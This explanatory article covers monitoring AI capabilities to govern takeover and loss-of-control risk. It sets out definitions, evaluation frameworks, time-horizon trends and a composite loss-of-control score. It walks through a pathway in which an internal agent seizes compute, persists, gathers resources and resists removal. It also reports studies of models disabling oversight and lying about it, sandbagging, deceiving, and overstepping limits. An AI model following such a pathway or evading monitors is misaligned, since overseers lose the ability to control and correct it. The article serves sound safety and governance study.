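# Monitoring Changes in AI Capabilities as a Governance Tool for Takeover Risk

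## Takeover, loss of control and the idea of tracking capabilities

Capability monitoring means measuring what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do, repeatedly and in comparable ways. Governments have ordinary reasons to want such measurements, such as planning for changes in employment or defending computer networks. A more unusual reason is that AI systems could one day take power away from people. A system would be harder to contain if it could work for weeks without help, break into computers, copy itself to new machines or carry out AI research, and people can test for these abilities. Monitoring for takeover risk concentrates on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, released or not.

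Worries about losing control of AI predate the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces them back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Experts still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find even human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The last argument holds only if someone is monitoring the systems well.

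### What takeover and loss of control mean

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive, irreversible power over human affairs against human wishes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the consequences of very fast AI progress, gives the usual account of how this might happen, in which AI systems come to outsmart humans, some pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and they disempower the people trying to control them.

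A takeover does not require anyone to die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any influence over civilization's direction. The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic means of regaining that influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes the work of the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes between domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over humans; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they simply become the ones who determine humanity's future.

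Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer constrain, correct or shut down an AI system, and takeover is its extreme form. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording leaves open whether people could later recover the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which the system must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", which makes sense because a response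 team can still regain control only in the first case.

The first edition of the same expert assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), separated active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. Somebody may have built or instructed a system to do this, but most research concerns unintended cases. In the passive form, people stop exercising control because they hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Competitive pressure can push them to do this.

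Capability tests are mostly relevant to the active form. A test of hacking skill, for example, will not show that a ministry has stopped checking a model's recommendations. To notice that, someone has to track where organizations use AI and what they let it decide.

A finer scale for severity comes from Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025); Apollo is an organization that tests AI models for deception and related behaviour. In that report Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and placed each on two axes. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then divided the range into three degrees:

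- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. The damage stays below the economic level at which US agencies speak of a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage or suffering that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events of maximal severity and permanence, with human extinction as the defining example.

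The boundaries are approximate, and the scheme has a gap that matters for takeover because Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both axes and left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. A takeover that left everyone alive would be as permanent as strict loss of control but would not match its main example. It still seems most sensible to put such a takeover at the strict end, because permanence makes both outcomes so bad.

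The three degrees are useful mainly for keeping alarms proportionate. A bill introduced in 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control to include any system that pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended. Read literally, this definition covers failures of present-day chatbots. Stix and colleagues warn that such loose vocabulary makes false alarms more likely, and that repeated false alarms would make people sceptical of the whole subject.

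### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for active loss of control. The system needs sufficient capability, meaning what it can do when it tries and is well set up. It needs a harmful propensity, meaning a tendency to use that capability against human control. Its deployment must also give it an opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a model with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new computing resources for itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

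A single experiment can be strong evidence of a model's capabilities but weak evidence of its propensities. In one laboratory study that the same assessment describes, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. This shows that those models were able to do it, but it is much weaker evidence of their propensity to do it, because the instruction pushed them in that direction.

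Propensity is closely tied to alignment, which is whether a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system could be controlled without being aligned. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but good enough safeguards might also control a misaligned one. How good the safeguards must be depends on what the system can do, which is one reason to measure capability even when the main concern is misbehaviour.

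The main reason to track capabilities is that developers can test them before any outsider is harmed. For example, a developer can put a model in a sealed computer network and test whether it can break into a machine. Waiting for real incidents is a poor substitute when those incidents could be severe because, as Uuk and colleagues note, people may be unable to detect them, trace their cause or recover from them.

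Evaluators could in principle test a model's propensity to misbehave just as early, but the results are harder to trust. Bad behaviour may be rare, or may appear only in situations the testers did not think of. Models also now regularly recognize that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they think they are unobserved. This affects capability tests too, because a model can deliberately underperform. But a model that succeeds at a hard task without cheating has the ability, even if it knew it was being tested, whereas good behaviour in a propensity test could mean that the model is well-intentioned, that it recognized the test, or that the test did not trigger its bad behaviour.

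Apollo Research disagrees with putting capability first, at least for now. It argues that the science is too immature to support systematic governance, and recommends managing opportunity instead, which means controlling where organizations deploy AI, what resources they connect it to and which permissions they grant. A company can give a system the minimum permissions its task requires without first settling what the system might be able to do. This is good advice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the premise, since experts do not agree on which combination or level of capabilities would be enough for loss of control. But restrictions only work on systems that cannot get around them, and Apollo's account of how society could become vulnerable includes a path on which advanced systems exploit weaknesses to widen their own access. Knowing how long a given set of restrictions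 will hold therefore requires some measure of capability.

### From a single test to a monitoring cycle

A safety test before release assesses one model on one date. Even an excellent test may not let a government tell whether the result is part of a gradual or a sudden increase in capabilities. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is continuing to measure it over time so that people can identify meaningful changes.

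Whittlestone and Clark use facial recognition as their example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project audited commercial systems and found that they worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. A year later a US standards agency tested more than a hundred systems and again found large disparities. Both were one-time audits. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous testing, partly because companies keep updating their products, so a year-old audit may not describe the current version.

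Assessments of what frontier models can do go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require. It also reported that the length of the tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That trend has held up better than the judgment. At that rate, task lengths grow by a factor of about 2.7 between February and December, so the judgment would have been out of date by the end of the year even if progress had not sped up.

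A monitoring system turns such measurements into decisions through a cycle of steps, and a weakness in any step can undermine the others.

Tracking capabilities begins with choosing indicators, which are measurable quantities or observed events whose changes are meant to signal changes in risk. Choosing an indicator requires some account of how the danger would arise. For example, self-copying is worth measuring because a system with copies elsewhere is hard to shut down. One widely used indicator is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

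The next step is to test each model under similar conditions so that the results can be compared. Testers must also put real effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through good prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Otherwise, an apparent jump in capability may only mean that this year's testers tried harder. Analysts then use a series of results to estimate the direction and speed of the trend, with a realistic range of error.

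The trend has to be compared with a threshold, which is a level of the indicator at which a stated action is due. The threshold should be fixed in advance, because a company or government that has just received an unwelcome result has a strong incentive to decide that the result is acceptable. When a reading reaches the threshold, or the trend indicates that one soon will, somebody issues a warning, and somebody with authority has to respond with more testing, tighter security, limits on deployment or a pause.

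How much time this gives depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose an indicator doubles every *d* months, the warning threshold is *T* and the danger begins at a higher level *D*. The lead time between warning and danger is then

*d* × log₂(*D*/*T*) months.

If, hypothetically, danger begins when models can handle 160-hour tasks and the warning comes at 40 hours, the task length must double twice between the two. The lead time is 14 months if task length doubles every seven months, but only eight if it doubles every four. Testing, publishing and persuading must all happen within that time, so a response that takes a year to organize is feasible in the first case but not in the second. Faster progress therefore shortens the warning time even if the threshold stays the same.

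The weakest point of the exercise is that nobody knows *D*, the dangerous level in the formula. It may depend on several capabilities at once, on the safeguards around the model and on how the model behaves. The evidence is still thin. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 recent studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, covering models released up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real deployments. Uuk and colleagues offer their assessment as a baseline for continued monitoring.

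### Where the proposal came from

In 2021, Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark, who worked at the AI developer Anthropic, argued that governments used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but had nothing comparable for AI. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard.

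They wanted many things measured, including harms from systems already in use, progress on standard benchmarks, the maturity of particular capabilities such as autonomous attack and defence of software, and the inputs to AI development: computing power, data, talent and money. They also expected comparisons between trends to be informative. For example, if AI for attacking computers improved much faster than AI for defending them, a government could put more money into defence.

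Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives for measurement and keep the core infrastructure, while paying universities and companies to do some of the work. In-house teams would produce results that fit actual policy decisions, and the state would gain staff who understood the technology. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a government might set up a measurement body with no real connection to the people who make decisions. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each for a department that had asked for the information.

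Early warning was one of six purposes the paper gave for monitoring AI. The computing power that goes into a language model is related to the model's potential impact, so tracking large concentrations of computing power could show which companies were about to build highly capable systems. Tracking progress towards more autonomous AI could prompt work on oversight before such systems were in wide use. Takeover does not appear in the paper, whose main examples are biased facial recognition, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Under its proposal, governments would test commercially available systems and see no more of a company's internal information than an ordinary customer could.

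Two years later that restraint was hard to maintain. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, adopted the 2021 definitions of measurement and monitoring and the comparison with inflation statistics. But OpenAI had created a new difficulty by releasing GPT-4 without disclosing its size, its training method or the computing power behind it, citing competition and safety. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that, without public monitoring, the gap between what companies and governments knew would widen, and this was at least one clear instance.

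Independent trackers missed unreleased models because they relied on what developers chose to publish. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore urged the UK government to build its own monitoring capacity without delay and to ask frontier developers to notify it when they began large training runs. The institute suggested that if companies would not share information voluntarily, the law could require disclosure for systems above a certain level of risk.

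### Who does the monitoring

In November 2023, four months after that publication, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. Both institutes have since changed their names.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and its research on autonomy covers whether models can do AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade control. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

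Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, and its official page was titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of national security risks, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its named priorities. These priorities do not include loss of control, although hacking skill is relevant to it.

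The center is also much smaller than AISI. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It also reported that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim about publishing needs some qualification, since NIST lists guidance under the center's new name, including a draft on evaluation practices open for comment until February 2027.

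The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is the regulator in this group, whereas the British and American institutes mainly test and advise. METR, a US non-profit, tests how well AI agents carry out long and difficult tasks, and it developed the time-horizon measure. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, collects information on AI models and the computing power, data and money used to build them. When the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed existing trackers in 2023, Epoch's database covered more than 500 models, the oldest from 1950.

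## Which capabilities a takeover would need

No single test can measure the ability to take over, so evaluators must break it into smaller abilities that they can test. One way is to write out a pathway, a sequence of events ending in loss of control or takeover. Evaluators then work out what an AI system would need at each step and design a test for each need. Every indicator then has a stated reason, and if someone shows that a system could skip a step, evaluators can tell which indicators matter less.

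### Working through one pathway

Suppose a company uses an AI agent internally to write software and gives it an account on the company's computing cluster. The agent starts unapproved jobs, keeps them running after its assigned work ends, gathers more resources, and survives the company's attempts to remove it.

| Step | What the system would need | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Gains unauthorized computing power | An account or other way in; knowledge of its own permissions; the skill to get around them | Ask the agent to run a forbidden job in a sealed copy of the cluster |
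| Persists | The ability to start and maintain copies of itself or other agents, and to avoid notice | Measure how long an unapproved job survives routine checks |
| Gathers resources | Long autonomous work; the ability to earn, steal or talk people into providing money and access | Set multi-day tasks in simulated markets and networks |
| Resists removal | Copies outside the company's reach; planning against people who are looking for it | Have a security team that knows about the intruder try to remove it |

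Some of these requirements are facts about the company, such as whether the agent has an account on the cluster. The company can check this in its own records and close the account. The others are abilities, and a test of an ability has to be precise enough for two evaluators to get the same answer. "Persists" is too vague for that. A usable test might give the agent an ordinary employee's access and count a run as successful if the unapproved job is still running after seven days and the security staff have not noticed it. The indicator would be the share of successful runs. Evaluators would tell the agent to attempt this, since they are testing capability rather than propensity.

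The agent has to complete every step, so the most informative indicator is usually the one for the step at which models fail most often. Suppose the agent would succeed at the four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, each given that it completed the earlier steps. Its chance of completing all four is the product of these numbers, about 5%. Raising the first three probabilities to 1 would increase that chance to only 10%, whereas raising the last from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase it to 25%.

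If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be about 64%. Real attempts would not be independent, because a company that caught one would look for others, but this would lower the risk only if the company caught one.

The evaluator METR has studied a similar pathway, which it calls a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment early that year, but could not have kept it running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents were good at software projects with easily checked results and much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating adversaries. For this pathway, progress in coding would probably matter less than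 progress in planning against opponents.

Evaluators could instead wait for signs that a pathway is under way, but they may have little time to act on them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts could detect loss of control from public information, considers an agent that acquires resources and exploits infrastructure, and notes that acquiring the resources could take only hours.

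The pathway in the table ends in loss of control. To take over, the system would also have to use its computing power and money to gain irreversible control of governments, armies or economies, and it is hard to build a test for that. Other pathways require different capabilities. For example, a system that a government had already put in charge of weapons would not need to steal computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the lack of detailed threat modelling as one of the main gaps in the evidence, so current lists of indicators are probably incomplete.

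### How the lists developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an influential early list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He named six "cognitive superpowers", broad skills at which a superintelligent system might greatly excel: intelligence amplification (making itself more intelligent), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom was reasoning about a hypothetical future system, so he could not test one for these skills.

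In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers could test for, and described each in terms of what a model could do. The researchers came from universities, non-profits and three leading developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic). Some entries are nearly whole pathways. "Self-proliferation", for instance, includes breaking out of a local environment, earning money, buying cloud computing and running many other AI systems.

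Seven capabilities now come up repeatedly in discussions of takeover, and most have a counterpart on at least one of the older lists.

| Capability | Bostrom's list (2014) | Shevlane and colleagues' list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | No separate entry | Long-horizon planning |
| Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offence |
| Self-copying | No separate entry | Self-proliferation |
| AI research | Intelligence amplification | AI development |
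| Persuasion | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception |
| Strategic planning | Strategizing | Political strategy; long-horizon planning |
| Awareness of its own situation | No separate entry | Situational awareness |

The table has no row for Bostrom's technology research and economic productivity, or for weapons acquisition, the remaining entry from 2023. These three would matter most late in a takeover, when a system needs material power, while the newer entries mostly concern early steps. A superintelligent system would presumably know that it was an AI system and where it was running, so Bostrom had little reason to list this as a separate skill. Real models have limited ability, so someone has to test them for this knowledge.

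Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text. A takeover would need these skills, but most ordinary AI products need them too, and a test that every recent model passes cannot show a change in risk.

Current lists still differ. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want) and evading oversight, but not hacking or AI research, which the report discusses elsewhere. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking, cites a shorter list made up of agency, deception, situational awareness, autonomous replication and AI research. Uuk and colleagues chose eight properties, several of which are tendencies rather than abilities, such as self-preservation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task through an unintended shortcut).

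The evidence is also much better for some capabilities than for others. Uuk and colleagues had seven assessments of strategic deception, and judged it weakly plausible. They had two studies of autonomous replication, which disagreed. A list of indicators can therefore make its entries look equally well supported when some have very little evidence behind them.

### What is necessary and what can be replaced

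The ability to work for a long time without help is close to necessary, because every step of the company pathway involves many actions and some unexpected obstacles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes sustained autonomous operation as a likely requirement. A system would also need some strategic planning, at least once people began working against it, and enough awareness of its situation to know what it could access and who might stop it.

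Most of the other capabilities have substitutes. A system can get into a computer by hacking it, by persuading an employee to share a password, or by receiving legitimate access from a careless administrator. It can steal computing power or earn money to rent it. It does not need to copy itself if supporters or unwitting customers run copies for it. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users can supply some missing capabilities, and that a system can outsource others to hired workers or other AI systems.

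Skill at AI research is the most general substitute for other capabilities. Bostrom argued that once a system can improve its own intelligence, all other intellectual abilities are within its "indirect reach", because it can develop the ones it lacks. A model that is poor at hacking but excellent at AI research might help build a successor that is good at both. But this route takes time, computing power and experiments, and inside a company many people would normally see the work. Automated AI research is therefore both a source of takeover risk and a useful early indicator of it.

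Every step in a pathway is necessary, but a system may have several ways to complete each one. If it has two independent ways of getting access, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its chance of succeeding by at least one of them is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%. If the weaker one relies on persuasion, training the system to be less persuasive might remove it but still leave a 50% chance. A system that cannot complete one of the steps by any route cannot complete the pathway.

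No single capability score is enough to track takeover risk. A model that hacks extremely well but loses track of its plans after an hour is a serious computer security risk but poorly equipped for a takeover. If the next version can work reliably for a month, it is much more dangerous even if its hacking score is the same. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities and called for research into which combinations would be worst. Experts still disagree about which those are, and Uuk and colleagues did not model how their eight properties interact.

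### Means, motive and opportunity

METR assesses AI agents in terms of means, motive and opportunity, as detectives traditionally do with suspects. It asks what harmful actions the agents are capable of, whether they would attempt them, and whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards around them. These questions correspond to capability, propensity and opportunity, the three conditions for active loss of control.

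An agent can have a motive in this sense without wanting power. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had acted egregiously to gain long-term power. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that takes extra computing power just to complete an assignment has still taken a first step along the company pathway.

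A developer can argue that a model is safe without knowing anything about its motives, as long as the model lacks the capabilities a takeover would need. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule for deciding when this argument stops working: a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Once a model meets that condition, its developer has to base the case for safety on the model's good behaviour and the restrictions around it.

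### A combined score for loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, have tried to turn this frame into a number. The work, led by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, appeared in November 2026. It divides the risk into three factors and the factors into 13 aspects, which the researchers measured with 29 tasks:

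- Misaligned motive, M, has five aspects and ten tasks. The aspects are curiosity (exploring beyond the authorized task), self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias in favour of AI interests, and sycophancy, which is seeking people's approval at the expense of truth or safety.
- Harm-enabling capability, C, has three aspects and eight tasks. The aspects are autonomy, cyber capability, and knowledge and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
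- Monitoring evasion, E, has five aspects and 11 tasks. The aspects are situational awareness, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), deception, persuasion and sabotage of oversight.

Some tasks are multiple-choice questions, while others have the model act as an agent in a sealed environment. The measure of autonomy, for instance, combines 35 tasks on parts of self-copying with 500 software repairs. One of the self-preservation tasks starts with dilemmas that a model answers the same way every time. The researchers then change each dilemma so that the model's usual answer threatens its survival, and count how often the model switches.

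Every task produces a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. An aspect's score is the average of its tasks, and a factor's score is the average of its aspects. The loss-of-control score is the product of the three factors:

LoC = M × C × E.

Here is an example with invented scores.

| Factor | Aspect scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Curiosity 0.1, self-preservation 0.4, power-seeking 0.3, pro-AI bias 0.6, sycophancy 0.6 | 0.4 |
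| Capability | Autonomy 0.8, cyber 0.7, weapons-related 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Evasion | Situational awareness 0.7, sandbagging 0.2, deception 0.5, persuasion 0.4, sabotage 0.2 | 0.4 |

The loss-of-control score is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112. For a particular scenario, the researchers can multiply just the scores for the relevant aspects. A scenario involving power-seeking, autonomy and sabotage would score 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.048.

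Multiplying the three factor scores ranks models differently from averaging them. A model with 0.5 on every factor gets 0.125, while a model with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 has the same average but gets only 0.045. Huang and colleagues want this result because they regard all three factors as necessary. In their view, a model with the motive and the capability to do harm remains controllable if it cannot evade monitoring.

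The score's predictive value was tested in 20 simulated scenarios, each combining one aspect from every factor and written in 20 versions. The 400 cases covered agents that change their own abilities without permission, undermine competing agents, pursue hidden aims, or work together to get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the risky act and a monitor running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, did not catch it.

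Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Across all 260 model-scenario pairs, it was 0.57. This is a harder test because the score has to predict where a model will fail as well as how often. Within the four groups of scenarios, the correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

The overall scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17 and did not depend on capability alone. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evasion. Models generally scored much higher on recognizing oversight than on acting against it, with averages of 0.71 for situational awareness, 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. These results support keeping the factors separate, since a governance system that tracked only capability would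 have treated GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as about equally risky.

The separate scores also helped in choosing a remedy. Huang and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the three aspects of motive where it had done worst. Its average failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was particularly good at, the rate fell to 22%.

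### How far to trust the score

The correlation of 0.84 is imprecise because it comes from only 13 models. The usual way to put a margin of error on a correlation is Fisher's transformation, which converts 0.84 into 1.22 on a scale where the standard error is 1/√(13 − 3), or about 0.32. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be anything from moderate to nearly perfect. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent, and five of the 13 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

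The correlation of 0.57 means the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates across model-scenario pairs. Chance may explain part of the rest. If a model's true failure rate is 30%, its measured rate on 20 cases will be 20% or less, or 40% or more, nearly half the time.

A bigger problem is that the failures were simulated, and in the examples that Huang and colleagues publish, the instructions encourage the risky act. In one, the instructions describe shutting down rivals as a normal way of competing for resources. In another, they explicitly direct the agent to keep a hidden copy of some malware. The failure rate therefore partly measures the agent's willingness to follow bad instructions. Since the scenarios also combine the same aspects as the score, the result is good evidence that simple tests can predict the results of more elaborate ones, but much weaker evidence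 that either kind predicts real loss of control. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations are needed.

Some of the components are also questionable. One curiosity task measures how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and counts more questions as more risk, although this would be good behaviour in most workplaces. The capability factor includes weapons-related knowledge, which the company pathway does not require, but does not measure AI research ability. Averaging also understates the risk when a system can get around oversight by any one of several methods. Its best method matters most, so weak scores on the others should lower the total less than they do here.

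Because the factors are multiplied, underestimating one of them can greatly lower the overall score. Suppose the model in the example hides some of its ability, so that its evasion score comes out at 0.1 when it should be 0.4. Its overall score drops from 0.112 to 0.028, a fall of three-quarters, whereas a simple average of the three factors would fall by only a fifth. The evasion factor is especially prone to this error because it is meant to measure skills that include hiding things from evaluators, so in the worst case, the model that is best at concealment gets one of the lowest scores.

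The three factors are also not always necessary, although the formula implies that they are. A model with no harmful motive of its own could still cause loss of control if someone instructed it to. A very capable system might not need to hide if it already had copies in so many places that nobody could remove them all. These exceptions matter more as capability rises, so the formula may work better for comparing present models than for setting a limit on future ones.

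The score also has no established danger threshold. Huang and colleagues describe the present range of 0.06 to 0.17 as below a substantial level, but multiplying three fractions gives a number smaller than any of them. A model with 0.55 on every factor would score about 0.17. For now the score is best used to rank models and find their weak points, and governments should not treat it as a measure of how close disaster is. The tested models also become outdated quickly. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.2, and by June 2026 METR had published an evaluation of its successor GPT-5.6 Sol.

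### Do capabilities set the pace?

Some researchers think that people who focus on capability misjudge where AI's effects come from. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor took a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is something like a separate species.

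Medicine illustrates the argument made by Kapoor and colleagues. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so better models alone would not bring cures quickly. They are writing about AI's effects in general, but the argument extends naturally to takeover. An AI system gains power over a hospital, a bank or an army largely because people decide to give it authority, and organizations make such decisions slowly. If so, capability scores could rise steeply while danger rises slowly, and governments would do better to strengthen society's resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defence.

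This is a good argument against reading a date for takeover directly off a capability trend. It is strongest for the later steps, in which a system has to turn computing power into control over physical resources and institutions. It is much weaker for the early steps, because an agent that exceeds its permissions does not wait for approval as a new drug must. In the company pathway, the agent already has access because AI developers use their own models internally, so the delays that slow lawful adoption would not stop it from starting an unapproved job.

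Slow institutions are also a reason for earlier warnings, because they take longer to respond. When adoption is slow, harm is likely to lag behind capability, so waiting for visible harm would waste the time this lag provides.

The two positions overlap. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, take the automation of AI research seriously, and plan to test for it regularly to get early warnings. The two sides disagree mainly about which tests to trust. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and in their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents wrote. People who track capabilities can accept much of this and add long, open-ended tasks to their measurements. They can also record how much access and authority organizations give AI systems.

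## How repeated tests become a trend

Repeating the same test shows a trend only until models pass nearly everything in it, and the harder test that replaces it has a different scale. To continue the trend across tests, METR converts scores into hours of human work, and Epoch AI links many tests statistically.

### From test runs to a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times people, paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average on which one very slow person has little influence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It reports that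 people typically made about four attempts at each task, and that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value for those.

Next, an AI model attempts each task six times, with tools and no human help. A program scores most of the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

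p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t))).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled human time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and exp(0) is 1, so *p* is one half. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *b* and *h* that best match the observed successes and failures. Because of the logarithms, the step from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as the step from 5 to 10 hours.

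The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

log h₈₀ = log h − 1.39/b,

where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. The two horizons can be far apart. For OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon only 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. With logarithms to base 2, these figures imply that *b* is about 0.57. The curve then predicts 86% success on 15-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

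The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an AI agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Evaluators therefore learn much more from new tasks than from extra runs of old ones.

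METR calculates the margin of error by resampling. It draws tasks and runs at random from its own results, allowing repeats, recalculates the horizon, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the answers form the confidence interval. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model failed too rarely to set a tighter limit. METR's data included 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

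### From horizons to a doubling time

To find the trend, researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per month, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. METR's first results, published in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months, which means horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year.

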